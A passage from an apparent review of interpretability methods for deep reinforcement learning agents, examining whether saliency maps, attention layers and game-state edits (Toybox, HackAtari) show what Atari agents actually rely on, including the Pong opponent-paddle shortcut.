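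A map can pass this test and still mark the wrong pixels. *A Survey on Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that researchers commonly remove the features an explanation marks as critical and measure how far the agent's performance falls. Huber and colleagues thought deletion was too similar to how perturbation methods make their maps, so they did the reverse. They started with a fully hidden frame and uncovered 84 pixels at a time, about 1.2% of the frame, beginning with those the map ranked highest. If the ranking is good, the output for the chosen action should recover quickly, which gives a large area under the curve.

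They hid the pixels with either black or random noise, then measured the Q-value of the chosen action and its advantage. The advantage is that Q-value minus the average Q-value over all actions, and it reflects the agent's choice more closely. As a baseline, they scored maps made of random numbers. The table gives the average scores for Ms. Pac-Man. Higher scores are better, and only scores in the same column are comparable.

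| Map | Q-value, black | Q-value, noise | Advantage, black | Advantage, noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Occlusion with black | 3.08 | 0.54 | 1.23 | −0.52 |
| Occlusion with grey | 0.32 | 2.98 | −0.13 | 0.44 |
| SARFA with black | 0.83 | 0.76 | 1.70 | −0.74 |
| SARFA with blur | 0.62 | 1.00 | 0.23 | 1.12 |
| Blur method | 0.66 | 0.75 | 0.15 | −0.03 |
| RISE | 1.01 | 1.10 | 0.21 | −0.01 |
| Random numbers | 0.53 | 0.85 | 0.06 | −0.22 |

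With the same agent and frames, changing the occlusion colour from black to grey took the method from far above the random baseline to below it on both black tests, and did the reverse on the noise tests. The blur method barely beat the random baseline in three columns and did worse in the fourth. Scores also varied widely between frames (the average of 3.08 had a standard deviation of 3.2), so a good average is weak evidence about any single map.

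Poor settings are unlikely to explain this, since the researchers had tried 4,918 combinations and kept the best that could produce a map within three seconds. They conclude that none of the methods can show in general which region mattered most for a decision. Each is suited to a narrower question. For example, SARFA with black can show which objects' presence affected the choice of action in Ms. Pac-Man, because the background is black and painting an object black removes it.

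The tests used to score saliency maps have the same weakness as the maps. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026), a study of breast MRI scans, notes that the results of such tests depend on the size of the image patches removed, what replaces them and which output the researcher measures. It also describes a benchmark by Hooker and colleagues, who removed the most salient features and then retrained the model so that it would be familiar with the altered images. Several saliency methods performed about as well as a random ranking of features.

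### Attributions that add up

Some methods seem more trustworthy because their scores must add up to a meaningful total. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) studies methods that are both complete and linear. A method is complete if its scores add up to the difference between the model's output for this input and its average output for some baseline, such as an all-black image. It is linear if, whenever the model's output is a sum of separate functions of each feature, each feature gets the score it would get if its function were the whole model. Two widely used methods, SHAP and Integrated Gradients, have both properties.

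They prove that when the possible models are as flexible as ordinary neural networks, no rule for reading these scores can guarantee doing better than random guessing at how the output responds when a feature changes. An invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose an output depends on the brightness *x* of one pixel as 4*x*(1 − *x*), with black (*x* = 0) as the baseline. At full brightness (*x* = 1), the output is 0, the same as at the baseline, so the only feature must receive a score of 0. Yet dimming the pixel to 0.5 raises the output from 0 to 1, so the zero score does not mean that the pixel has no effect.

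The guarantee fails in the worst case. This doesn't show how often the scores mislead in practice, but Bilodeau and colleagues also found failures on average in experiments with eight standard datasets. The theorem does not apply directly to layer-wise relevance propagation, whose scores add up to the output itself rather than to a difference from a baseline. But it does mean that adding up correctly is no evidence that a score predicts the effect of a change. Bilodeau and colleagues instead suggest deciding exactly which change matters, then running the model many times with that change. For a game-playing agent, this amounts to testing reliance directly.

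### Human gaze as a yardstick

When no one knows what an agent relies on, researchers can at least compare its saliency maps with where good players look. Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2020) did this for six Atari games in *Machine versus Human Attention in Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks*. They trained a network on eye-tracking recordings of expert players, who had played almost frame by frame so that they had time to look properly. The network predicted where a person would look in any frame, including frames that only the agents had reached. They then made blur maps for agents trained with PPO.

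The correlation between agents' saliency maps and predicted human gaze rose from 0.170 before training to 0.320 after it. During training, this similarity to gaze had an average correlation of 0.813 with the game score. Anything that changes steadily during training will correlate with the score to some extent, but the correlations were lower for similarity to two control models, at 0.404 for a model of movement on the screen and −0.258 for a model of conspicuous colours and edges. Agents seem to play better when they pay attention to roughly the same places as people.

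This does not yet show that an agent relies on the objects people look at. The comparison uses blur maps, so it has the same faults they do, including the weak dependence on the output layer. The correlation of 0.170 before any training shows that a network can partly match human gaze without having learned anything about the game. Gaze also records only a location, and an agent may be using the wrong feature of whatever is there, such as an enemy's colour instead of its direction of travel.

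In Guo and colleagues' data, some agents looked in the right place but acted badly. The researchers collected 100 frames per game from just before an agent lost a life. In Ms. Pac-Man and Seaquest, the agents' saliency maps were more like human gaze in these frames than in ordinary ones. In one frame, the map highlighted both Ms. Pac-Man and a ghost, where a person would also look, but the agent ran into the ghost. The researchers describe such cases as good perception with a bad policy. In Montezuma's Revenge, by contrast, the maps became less human-like before a death, and the agent in their example failed to attend to an enemy.

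A mismatch with gaze does not prove a fault either. People can keep track of something without looking at it, and eye tracking does not record this. Guo and colleagues found that saliency maps highlighted the number of remaining lives in Breakout for agents trained to value distant rewards almost as much as immediate ones. Players seldom look at this number because they can remember it. Guo and colleagues recommend using unusual mismatches to choose hypotheses, then testing them by changing the game state.

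Researchers still use a related measure, the overlap between a saliency map and the objects they consider relevant. *Salience-Invariant Consistent Policy Learning for Generalization in Visual Reinforcement Learning* (2025) presents a training method for simulated robots that must ignore distracting video backgrounds. It reports that its agents' maps match the task-relevant pixels better than those of rival methods, with an F1 score (a combined measure of missed and wrongly marked pixels) of 0.566, compared with 0.463 for the next best. Such a score depends on both what the agent uses and how accurately the map shows it. A saliency method that outlined every moving object would score well even if the agent were using something else, and an accurate map of an agent using a shortcut would score badly. Sensible-looking maps have misled people about Pong agents in this way.

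### Attention profiles and the evidence from behaviour

Beylier and colleagues (2025) give the best reply to these criticisms. They accept that researchers have read too much into individual maps, so they turn the maps into numbers, compare many agents, and check the comparisons against behaviour.

Their measure, the hierarchical attention profile, uses relevance propagation twice. The first pass starts at the network's output and finds how much relevance each of the 512 units in the last hidden layer receives. The researchers keep the smallest set of units that accounts for at least 90% of it. A second pass starts at each of these units and traces its activity back to the pixels. For an object *o*, the profile is

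h(o) = (1/N) Σₓ Σₖ Rₖ(x) · Rₖ,ₒ(x)

Here *x* runs over the N labelled frames and *k* over the retained units. Rₖ is the relevance of unit *k* to the output, and Rₖ,ₒ is the fraction of that unit's activity that comes from the object's pixels. Suppose two units account for 70% and 30% of the relevance in a frame, and half of the first unit's activity and a fifth of the second's come from the bricks. The bricks then score 0.7 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.41 for that frame.

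The profile includes only frames in which every listed object is present and none overlap. This keeps the labels unambiguous, but it may leave out the moments when the ball hits the paddle or a brick, which are among the most important in the game.

The Breakout comparison used ten agents per algorithm. About 60% of the relevance was on the bricks for DQN and its variant QR-DQN, compared with about 20% for A2C and PPO. The researchers measured the effect of recolouring the bricks by comparing the average reward over ten games with the reward in the unaltered game, using Δr = (altered − unaltered) / unaltered. During training, Δr approached −1 for DQN and QR-DQN, which lost nearly all their points, and stayed around 0 for A2C and PPO.

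The researchers also recoloured the score display and the wall above the bricks, which altered a similar number of pixels, to test whether the agents would fail after any change to the screen. This had no measurable effect on any of the four, so the failure was specific to the object with the high relevance. The agents' poor play also shows that their dependence on the bricks affected their choice of action. This matters for DQN because a Q-value ought to depend on the bricks, which determine how many points are left to win, and that dependence need not affect which action the agent chooses.

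A further experiment varied the size of the replay buffer to change the amount of relevance on the bricks, then tested robustness. The buffer is a store of past experience that DQN and QR-DQN revisit many times as they learn, and A2C and PPO don't use one. With larger buffers, the relevance on the bricks rose from about 25% to about 60%. DQN agents with smaller buffers put less relevance on the bricks and coped better with the recolouring at a similar score. The effect was weaker for QR-DQN, and each condition had only three agents. Even so, finding that relevance on the bricks rises with vulnerability is better evidence than a single difference between algorithms.

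Recolouring the bricks only tests whether an agent depends on their colour. The A2C and PPO agents may have ignored the bricks, or used them in a way that the new colour did not affect. Removing or moving bricks would help distinguish these possibilities.

The other main experiment used a custom Pong with two balls. In one version, the first ball worked as usual and the second earned nothing. In another, the agent also gained a point each time it hit the second ball and lost one each time it missed. Relevance was mostly on the first ball when the second earned nothing, and mostly on the second ball when it affected the score. The researchers then gave 20 agents from each version 100 trials in which they could reach either ball but not both. The agents most often went for the ball with more relevance. Agents that earned nothing from the second ball still had some relevance on it, and they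 sometimes went for it.

Beylier and colleagues report that swapping the balls' colours left these preferences unchanged, and conclude that the agents had learned which ball mattered rather than responding to low-level cues. The experiment does not fully support that conclusion, because they trained new agents with the colours exchanged and compared their attention profiles, so no agent was tested on colours different from those it had trained with. The swap also made little difference to what the agents received. One ball was near-white and the other yellow, but the game converts every frame to grey before the agent receives it, and under the standard conversion their brightnesses are about 236 and 226 out of 255.

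### Where the methods disagree

Beylier and colleagues repeated their main analyses with plain gradients, with SmoothGrad (which averages gradients over noisy copies of the input) and with the blur method. The comparisons mostly held, with DQN and QR-DQN favouring the bricks under every method and the agents in two-ball Pong favouring the same ball. But the amounts of relevance differed between methods. In the custom Pong games, the three alternatives put more than 60% of the relevance on the background, while relevance propagation put most of it on the objects.

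The researchers take this as support for relevance propagation, whose maps are sharper. But the maps are supposed to show whether the agents use the objects, so we can't assume that they do when choosing between kinds of map. Gradients and blurs spill over the edges of small objects, which probably accounts for part of the difference, but an agent might also use something in the background. The maps alone cannot distinguish between these explanations.

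Two other results suggest caution about absolute percentages. When the researchers doubled the size of the ball in Pong, its share of the relevance was already much higher at the start of training, before the agent could have learned to use it. In a task where a simulated arm presses buttons, the buttons received more relevance if they moved around during training. The difference was significant with relevance propagation (p = 0.009), but the test with gradients was inconclusive.

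To find out which method is right, we would need a complex system whose workings we already know. Maier and colleagues are building one from the Atari console. They rewrote it so that researchers can compute gradients through it, and it still reproduces all 64 supported games exactly. In Space Invaders, they asked how the joystick affects the screen. The joystick moves the player's cannon, but the ordinary gradient was zero everywhere because the cannon's position is a whole number and has no slope. After they replaced that step with a smooth approximation, all of the gradient for pushing right fell on the cannon. They could recognise the first result as wrong only because they knew how the console works. They have not yet ranked saliency methods this way or applied the approach to a trained agent.

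### Which conclusions need an intervention

If a blur-based saliency map of a Breakout agent is bright over the bricks, then blurring the bricks in that frame changes the measured output, because the method blurs each region and measures the change. It is also reasonable to compare agents using the same frames, object labels and method, and the comparison is more convincing if other saliency methods give the same ordering. A bright region that should be irrelevant to the task, such as the score display in Amidar, is a good reason to run an experiment.

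To support the stronger claim that the agent relies on the bricks to choose its actions, a researcher has to alter the bricks in a way the game could produce, leave everything else unchanged, and record the action probabilities or the score. As a control, the researcher also has to make an equally large change to something with low saliency, as Beylier and colleagues did when they recoloured the wall and score. Ranking objects by importance requires a separate edit for each one, because an object's brightness on the map depends on its size and on the saliency method.

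A region that a saliency map leaves dark also needs testing, because the agent may have a second cue that stands in for the object there, or it may remember the object from earlier frames. Claims about strategy require the most work. To show that an agent aims for tunnels, a researcher would have to put tunnels in several places and record where the agent sends the ball.

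## Does an attention layer reveal what an agent uses?

An attention layer, unlike a saliency map, is part of the agent's network. It weights the image locations, and the rest of the agent works from the weighted result. If the agent can use only what the layer passes on, the weights should be enough to show what it relies on.

Soft attention layers blend all locations in proportion to their weights, while hard attention layers pick a few locations and discard the rest.

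### Soft attention in an Atari agent

In Mott and colleagues' agent, a convolutional network with a memory of earlier frames turns each colour frame into a 27-by-20 grid with 128 numbers at each location. Eight of these numbers form the location's key, which the agent uses for matching. The other 120 form its value, the content that the layer can pass on. Every key and value also gets a fixed code of 64 numbers for the location's position on the screen.

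A second memory network chooses the actions. From its state after the previous step, a small network computes four queries, each as long as a key with its position code. Each query **q** then produces its own attention map in three steps:

1. Score each location by how well its key matches the query: Sᵢⱼ = Σₗ qₗ Kᵢⱼₗ
2. Turn the scores into weights that sum to one, using a softmax over the whole grid: Aᵢⱼ = exp(Sᵢⱼ) / Σ exp(S)
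3. Add up the values, each multiplied by its weight: a = Σᵢⱼ Aᵢⱼ Vᵢⱼ

The four sums, called answers, go to the action-choosing network along with the queries, the last action and the last reward.

In an invented example with three locations, the query is (2, 1) and each location's value is a single number, the height of whatever is there.

| Location | Key | Score | Weight | Height | Weight × height |
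|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ball | (1, 1) | 3 | 0.84 | 120 | 101.3 |
| Opponent's paddle | (0, 1) | 1 | 0.11 | 40 | 4.6 |
| Score display | (0, 0) | 0 | 0.04 | 200 | 8.4 |

The answer is about 114, close to the ball's height but not equal to it. Doubling the query to (4, 2) raises the ball's weight to 0.98 and the answer to 119. The score display has a smaller weight than the paddle but contributes more to the answer because its value is larger, so even at this stage a larger weight doesn't always mean a larger contribution.

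The sum is a bottleneck because it combines 540 locations into one vector. The grid holds 69,120 numbers before the position codes are added, and the four answers together hold 736. If a query spreads its weight over many locations, their contents can blur together, so an agent that needs to know exactly where the ball is has reason to concentrate its weight there. However, Mott and colleagues point out that an agent could keep the contents of a broad query separate by storing different information in different channels, and some of their attention maps were quite diffuse.

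With this design, the agent's median score over 57 Atari games was 407%, compared with 285% for a strong network without attention. On this scale, random play is 0% and a human player is 100%.

### How Mott and colleagues checked their maps

The attention weights fell mostly on the player's character, enemies, power-ups and the score, but in some games also on empty parts of the screen. In Breakout, an attention map would settle on a point in the ball's path, and the paddle moved once the ball crossed it. In Space Invaders, two such spots followed the player's ship, one on each side, and the ship dodged when a bullet entered either one. Mott and colleagues call these spots "trip-wires". A blur map would leave these empty spots dark, so here the attention layer can show something that perturbation misses.

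One experiment tested whether attention affects actions by pasting a fish into the frames of Seaquest at a time and place where no fish appeared in training. The agent put attention weight on the fish, moved towards it, fired and turned away. The fish existed only in the pixels, so the shot couldn't destroy it, and the agent turned back and fired again. This intervention shows that the agent relied on the fish in that episode, but it is weaker evidence about the attention map, because an agent without an attention layer might have fired at the fish too. The result is also illustrated with only a single sequence. A stronger test would paste in many fish and check whether the agent ignores those that receive little weight.

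They also made blur saliency maps for Ms. Pac-Man. The policy map matched one of the four attention maps, and the value map matched another, which scanned the paths ahead. The agreement is reassuring, but they judged it by eye, and blur maps have faults too. The value map's match also means that a bright area in an attention map may concern only the predicted return and have little to do with the next move.

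The last check set every weight below a tenth of the largest one to zero and rescaled the rest. In the invented example, this would remove the score display, keep the paddle and change the answer from 114 to 110. Over 15 runs per setting, the agents' scores were 88% of their original level in Breakout (± 11 points), 89% in Ms. Pac-Man (± 13), 98% in Space Invaders (± 12) and 116% in Seaquest (± 29). The agents evidently did not depend much on the many tiny weights, though errors this large could hide a loss of about 10%. The test also doesn't show which of the large weights mattered.

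### Queries that ignore memory

Because the queries come from memory, the agent can look for different things at different moments. To test whether this matters, Mott and colleagues trained two variants on seven games. One used the same queries in every frame, and the other had no queries and weighted each location by the size of its key. Both had median scores of about 275%, compared with 541% for the agent with memory-based queries.

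They report large drops in six of the seven games, but their own scores are tied at about 275% in Enduro, a racing game. In Seaquest, the fixed queries scored 1,436% and the memory-based design scored 28%. They suggest that the agent has little need for sequential decisions there because the enemies follow such a regular pattern. However, the same memory-based design scored 547% in their main results, so differences between training runs may explain part of the gap.

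Memory helps the agent but makes its attention maps harder to interpret. Two identical frames can produce different maps if the agent remembers different things, and an object can affect the next action through memory after its attention weight has dropped to zero.

### What a weighted location contains

A high attention weight on the ball's location may pass on information about something near the ball, or about something that was elsewhere a moment ago, so an attention map may not show which objects the agent uses. Given the layer sizes that Mott and colleagues report, neighbouring grid locations are 8 pixels apart, but the features at each one depend on a window of 36 by 36 pixels in the current frame. Information also spreads between locations through the visual memory, which widens the window by 16 pixels for every step back in time. Eight steps back, or about half a second of play,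 the window for a central location is as wide as the screen.

In *Pay Attention to What and Where?*, Pham and Cangelosi (2025) examined the videos that Mott and colleagues published and found attention maps that did not line up with the objects. In Space Invaders, one map was shifted to the upper left of the enemies and another to the lower left. In other games, including Boxing and Ice Hockey, they could not relate the maps to the screen at all, even though the agents had learned to play to some extent. They attribute these problems to overlapping filter windows. The overlap makes several grid locations pick up the same object, and enlarging the grid to screen size then puts the weights in slightly the wrong places.

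Their own agent computes its attention from windows that don't overlap and uses overlapping ones only afterwards. They report that its maps were clear and accurate in all 57 Atari games and that its scores were comparable to an ordinary network's. This design should fix the problem of location, but they judged the maps by eye and did not test whether changing a highlighted object changed the agent's actions. Their layer also has no bottleneck like Mott and colleagues'. It multiplies the features at each location by that location's weight and passes on the whole grid, so later layers could amplify features that the weights had reduced.

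Nikulin, Ianina and colleagues (2019), in *Free-Lunch Saliency via Attention in Atari Agents*, measured how such choices affect game scores. They added an attention module to the standard Atari network and trained five agents per game with PPO. In the basic version, the attention weights need not sum to one, and the module passes on the whole grid. The table gives average scores.

| Agent | BeamRider | Breakout | Enduro | Ms. Pac-Man | Seaquest | Space Invaders |
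|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attention | 6,949 | 618 | 3,808 | 4,874 | 1,920 | 3,867 |
| Attention module | 6,634 | 624 | 5,094 | 5,421 | 2,440 | 9,359 |
| Weights sum to one | 6,584 | 598 | 4,524 | 3,409 | 1,161 | 11,206 |
| Grid summed to one location | 3,356 | 520 | 1,917 | 4,317 | 1,150 | 1,847 |
| Summed, with sharper maps | 866 | 532 | 2,114 | 4,977 | 1,368 | 1,549 |

The basic module barely lowers the agent's scores. Its high averages in Space Invaders are poor evidence of an improvement because their standard deviations exceed 10,000. The module's maps are coarse, however, because each weight covers a 36 by 36 pixel window in an 84 by 84 pixel image. The version with sharper maps uses 13 by 13 pixel windows and scores much lower.

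Except in BeamRider, most of the loss in score seems to come from summing the grid, which discards the positions of objects. Nikulin and colleagues present the loss as a trade-off between score and clarity, but when both versions sum the grid, their sharper version beats the coarse one in four of the six games. Mott and colleagues avoided the loss by attaching position codes, which Nikulin and colleagues did not try.

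The sharper maps also matched human players' eye movements no better overall. On a measure where zero is chance, they scored −0.14 in Ms. Pac-Man and −0.23 in Space Invaders, although they matched well in Breakout.

### Whether attended information gets used

Even if the ball's features describe only the ball, the later layers may not use them. In the invented example, if the action network multiplied the answer by zero, the ball would have no effect on the action, but the ball's attention weight would still be 0.84.

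Researchers have debated this mainly for models that process text. Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, tested whether attention weights agree with the effect of deleting a word. According to the summary in the reply, *Attention is not not Explanation* (2019), the weights correlated only weakly with deletion effects and with gradients, while those two measures agreed well with each other. Jain and Wallace also found that very different weights could leave a trained model's output nearly the same. Mixed features could explain this, because if neighbouring positions carry much the same information, it matters little which one gets the weight.

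The reply questioned whether those substitute weights prove much. *A General Survey on Attention Mechanisms in Deep Learning* (2022) reports that the reply found them to perform less reliably than the learned weights. This weakens the argument from substitution but doesn't explain why the learned weights tracked the effects of deletion so poorly.

Later work on models that take images supports a middle position, that attention carries some information about what a model uses but attention maps can miss large differences in how the model processes what it attends to. *VAttnPO* (2026), which introduces a training method for vision-language models, reports a pilot study in which intervening on pieces of the input with high attention ranks changed the model's behaviour by a different amount than intervening on pieces with low ranks, even after allowing for their average position. *STAR* (2026)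 steers a robot-control model by editing its internal activity. After the edit, the share of attention on the object to be handled stayed close to its usual level, so the attention maps did not reveal the change.

Changing the input can test what a model relies on without an attention map. Razlighi, Mahdavi Amiri and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the Next Best Move with Visual Diffusion Models*, trained an image generator on solved chess puzzles, without reinforcement learning, to mark the best move on a picture of the board. They then removed or shifted one piece at a time. The model kept the original move 82% of the time when it was still best, and 35% of the time when the change made another move best. In one puzzle, they also measured how much the model's confidence in its move fell as they removed each piece. It fell most when they removed the pieces that made the checkmate work.

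*What Do World Models Learn in RL?* (Zhang, 2026) studied a network that learns to predict the next frame of the Atari game Breakout. Agents can use such a network as a simulator. The network represents each frame as 16 tokens in a 4-by-4 grid. Some of its attention heads concentrated on particular regions, but Zhang tested which tokens mattered by replacing them one at a time. Replacing the token that covers the score and some bricks changed about half of the network's predicted tokens, more than any other replacement. The ranking was nearly the same whether the substitute was zero, an average or a random token, so it is more trustworthy than an occlusion map that depends on the colour of the covering square. But the test can't separate the effect of the score from that of the bricks, because one token covers both.

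Researchers still present attention weights as evidence of what an agent focuses on. *Object-Centric World Models for Causality-Aware Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes an agent that receives a separate representation of each object. Its attention weights concentrated on task-relevant objects, while versions with parts of the design removed spread their weights over other objects or the background. Separate representations make it clearer which object a weight belongs to, but showing that the agent acts on those objects would still require changing them and checking whether its actions change.

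### Hard selection

Tang, Nguyen and Ha (2020), in *Neuroevolution of Self-Interpretable Agents*, went further and discarded most of the image. Their agent shrinks each frame to 96 by 96 pixels and cuts it into 529 overlapping patches of 7 by 7. Each patch is a list of 147 numbers (49 pixels in three colours), and the patches form the rows of a table X. Two small learned tables, W_k and W_q, reduce every patch to a key and a query of four numbers each. The agent then computes

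A = softmax(X W_k (X W_q)ᵀ / √147)

with the softmax applied to each row. This is self-attention, in which the image supplies the queries as well as the keys. Tang and colleagues describe it as a vote: row *i* shows how patch *i* divides one vote among all the patches. The column totals give each patch's importance, and the agent keeps the ten patches with the highest totals.

The controller, a memory network with 16 units, receives only the centre positions of those ten patches (20 numbers per frame), not their colours or contents. Picking the top ten patches has no useful gradient, so the agent was trained with an evolutionary algorithm, which repeatedly tests many variants and moves towards the better ones.

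The whole agent has 3,667 parameters. In CarRacing, where it drives along random tracks seen from above, it averaged 914 points, and researchers count the task as solved at 900. In DoomTakeCover, where it dodges monsters' fireballs, it averaged 1,125 points, and the threshold is 750. The selected patches lay mostly along the edges of the road in CarRacing and on fireballs, monsters and walls in DoomTakeCover.

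With this design, if an edit to the screen leaves the same ten positions in the same order, the controller receives exactly the same input. If its memory is also the same, it must act the same way. Details in a discarded patch cannot reach the controller, as they can with soft attention. The patches are also cut from the raw frame, so they contain nothing from earlier frames or from outside their borders.

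But a discarded patch can still help decide which patches the agent selects. Suppose there are three patches and the agent keeps one:

| Votes from | To A | To B | To C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| B | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| C | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.1 |
| Total | 1.1 | 1.6 | 0.3 |

The agent keeps B. If an edit to patch C changes only C's votes, to 0.7 for A and 0.2 for B, the totals become 1.6 for A and 1.1 for B, and the agent keeps A instead. The agent's action depends on C even though the map never highlights it. In the real agent, 519 discarded patches vote in every frame. Selection also doesn't guarantee that the controller uses all ten positions.

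### Driving and dodging in changed scenes

Tang and colleagues tested the agents in altered versions of both games without retraining them. In CarRacing, they changed the colours of the road and grass, put black bars at the sides of the screen, or added a red blob near the car. They compared their agent with one trained using PPO and two that use a world model, a network that learns to compress and predict frames.

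| Agent | Original | New colours | Side bars | Red blob |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard attention | 914 | 866 | 900 | 898 |
| PPO | 865 | 505 | 615 | 855 |
| World model | 901 | 655 | 166 | 446 |
| Evolved world model | 859 | 442 | 675 | 833 |

In DoomTakeCover, the hard-attention agent scored 934 with higher walls, 1,120 with a new floor and 1,035 with a block of text on the screen. The world-model agent fell from 959 to between 218 and 243. The attention agent was the most robust, although two other agents performed well with the red blob.

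The agent failed other tests. When the researchers added a fake lane beside the road, the agent crossed over and drove on it. When they replaced the grass with an online video, it stopped at a cat with a white belly. With random noise in place of the grass, it selected only noise and scored −58. Tang and colleagues acknowledge that their milder changes were "catered to attention-based methods". Those changes left the important objects unaltered, and the researchers expect that altering them could hurt their agent as much as the other agents, or more.

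They also trained new agents with the noise present from the start. These agents still selected only noise, yet they averaged 452 points with five patches, 577 with ten and 660 with twenty. This may be because the noise covered only the ground beside the road, so the positions of the noisy patches showed roughly where the road was not. In that case, the road would determine the steering without being selected.

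Tang and Ha (2021), in *The Sensory Neuron as a Transformer*, replaced the grass with each of four still pictures. The original agent's average fell from 901 to between −107 and −56. They then added another attention layer in front of the hard selection and trained the combination on the ordinary game, where it scored 801. With the four pictures, it scored 646, 503, 661 and 171. These four scores are much higher than the original agent's, but the new layer builds each of its outputs from patches all over the screen, so selecting ten outputs no longer limits the controller to ten places.

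It is also unclear whether the Doom agent uses the fireballs it attends to. In *Neuroevolution of Self-Attention Over Proto-Objects* (2025), Pinto and Tavares retrained the patch agent on a smaller budget and compared it with one that selects a single region of uniform colour. The single-region agent's image processing removed the fireballs. It tracked the rightmost monster and moved rhythmically from side to side, which works because the monsters aim at the player's current position. It averaged 931 points and the patch agent averaged 959, a difference that was not significant (p = 0.41).

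Pinto and Tavares suggest that the patch agent may also rely on regular movement and ignore the fireball positions it receives. Equal scores can't establish this, since two agents can survive equally long by different methods. Another version of their agent, which selected ten regions and had a larger attention module, seemed to react more to fireballs and scored 1,193. Hard selection makes the question easy to test because the controller receives only 20 numbers. A researcher could change the ones that give a fireball's position, keep the others fixed and see whether the agent still moves the same way.

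## What happens when an object is hidden, moved or changed?

Editing one input in one frame can show that an agent's next action depends on that input, but the agent might recover a moment later and lose nothing. To test whether the dependence affects its play, researchers keep an object changed for many whole games, without training the agent on the altered version, and compare the scores with those from the ordinary game.

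A whole game is also harder to interpret than a single frame. Once the agent acts differently, later frames also differ for reasons other than the edit itself. A lower score therefore shows that the edit hurt the agent's performance, but not how.

### Editing the picture or editing the game

A researcher can test how the opponent's paddle affects an agent's play in Pong by editing either the frames the agent receives or the game's internal state. If the researcher paints over the paddle in the frames, the opponent still moves and returns the ball, but the ball appears to bounce off nothing. If the researcher changes the internal state, for example by making the paddle stand still, the game still draws every object in its usual shape and colour. But this edit can also change the task, since an opponent that stands still may be easier to beat.

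Editing a game's state requires access that the standard software barely provides. *ToyBox* (2018) notes that the Arcade Learning Environment outputs only the screen image or the console's 1,024 bits of memory. For *Toybox* (2019), Tosch, Clary and colleagues therefore wrote editable copies of Breakout, Amidar and Space Invaders. They had no source code for the originals, so the copies are not exact. To check the copies, they trained ten agents with each of three algorithms. The agents reached similar scores in the copies and the originals of Breakout and Amidar. The Space Invaders scores aren't comparable because the copy has only the first level.

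Researchers used Toybox to test whether a Breakout agent aims for tunnels. For each brick in turn, they removed all the others in its column, so that one more hit would complete a tunnel, and timed how long the agent took to hit it. The agent cleared one central column very quickly and the column to its left a little more slowly, but took about the same time on most of the others. It sent the ball to the same places whatever the wall looked like. These results come from only one agent.

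*HackAtari* (Delfosse, Blüml and colleagues, 2024) alters the original games by overwriting the console's memory during play. This requires knowing what each memory cell does. In Freeway, where a chicken crosses a ten-lane road, cells 77 to 86 hold the colours of the cars and cells 33 to 43 control their movement. Writing the same number into all the movement cells makes the cars drive side by side.

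With either system, an edit can fail without warning. Pong stores the height of the opponent's paddle in cells 21 and 50, but only a change to cell 21 moves the paddle. The program overwrites any change to cell 50 on the next step. In Amidar, the enemies seem to follow a stored list of positions, so an enemy moved by a researcher jumps back to the next position on the list. Tosch and colleagues therefore wrote alternative movement rules, including one that makes enemies chase the player on sight.

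### How the Pong shortcut came to light

Delfosse and colleagues discovered the Pong shortcut with agents whose decisions a person can read. These agents, called SCoBots, receive a list of objects and their positions instead of pixels. Fixed formulas turn the list into relations, such as the distance between two objects, and a small network uses them to choose an action. After training, the researchers convert the network into a decision tree, a series of yes-or-no questions about the relations. In one Pong frame, the tree used the vertical distance between the two paddles to choose a move and made little use of information about the ball.

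This led the researchers to measure how closely the opponent's paddle follows the ball, and then to test whether ordinary pixel-based agents use the same shortcut. Saliency maps for PPO and DQN agents highlighted the ball and both paddles, which looks sensible, since a good player might watch the opponent to hit the ball past it. But when the researchers made the opponent invisible without changing how it played, the agents' scores fell to about the level of random play. A Pong score is the agent's points minus the opponent's, in a game to 21. The PPO agents had averaged 16.4 in the ordinary game, and random play averages −20.7. A DQN agent that easily beat the visible opponent could no longer return the ball, even though the ball's appearance and movement had not changed.

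Another version, called Lazy Enemy, leaves the opponent visible but freezes its paddle from the moment it returns the ball until the agent hits the ball back. During that time, the paddle's position shows where the ball was when the opponent hit it. In *HackAtari*, Delfosse and colleagues report that PPO agents' scores fell from 16.0 to −12.6, equivalent to losing roughly 21 to 8.

The saliency maps correctly highlighted the opponent's paddle, which the agents did depend on. But the maps could not show how the agents used it, and the natural guess was mistaken. The two tests also don't show that the agents ignored the ball, because both tests changed only the opponent. For example, an agent might take the height from the opponent's paddle and the timing from the ball.

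The opponent's paddle is not necessary for good play. When Delfosse and colleagues removed it from the SCoBots' list of objects, the agents still learned to win.

### Thirty-two altered games

Blüml and colleagues used a larger version of HackAtari to find out how common such failures are. They tested agents on 32 altered versions of 17 games (their main text gives 30, but their list contains 32). The pixel-based agents came from six algorithms: DQN, three algorithms based on it (C51, MDQN and i-DQN), PPO, and IMPALA, which gathers experience from many copies of a game in parallel. Each type of agent played each version 30 times. Most of the changes were meant to make the game easier or leave its difficulty unchanged, because a harder game could lower any player's score.

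To compare games with different scoring, they calculated

Change = [(M′ − R′) − (M − R)] / |M − R|

M and M′ are the agent's scores in the original and altered games, and R and R′ are the scores of random play. A change of −100% means the agent did no better than random play in the altered game. PPO's score fell from 18 to −15 when the Pong opponent stood still, and random play scores about −20.6 in both versions. PPO's lead over random play therefore shrank from 38.6 points to 5.6, a change of −85%. IMPALA's score fell from 9 to 6, a change of −10% in its lead over random play.

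The table gives average scores before and after six of the changes, including those of the people who took part in the study.

| Change | PPO | IMPALA | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pong: opponent stands still after its return | 18 → −15 | 9 → 6 | −15 → −12 |
| Freeway: all cars stopped | 31 → 8 | 33 → 35 | 18 → 36 |
| Frostbite: ice floes aligned and still | 301 → 9 | 281 → 0 | 1,373 → 7,540 |
| Kangaroo: no monkeys or coconuts | 13,525 → 0 | 6,244 → 0 | 460 → 2,431 |
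| Ms. Pac-Man: different maze | 7,225 → 357 | 3,652 → 631 | 997 → 674 |
| Space Invaders: shields 3 pixels to the right | 1,406 → 1,158 | 11,514 → 8,252 | 238 → 287 |

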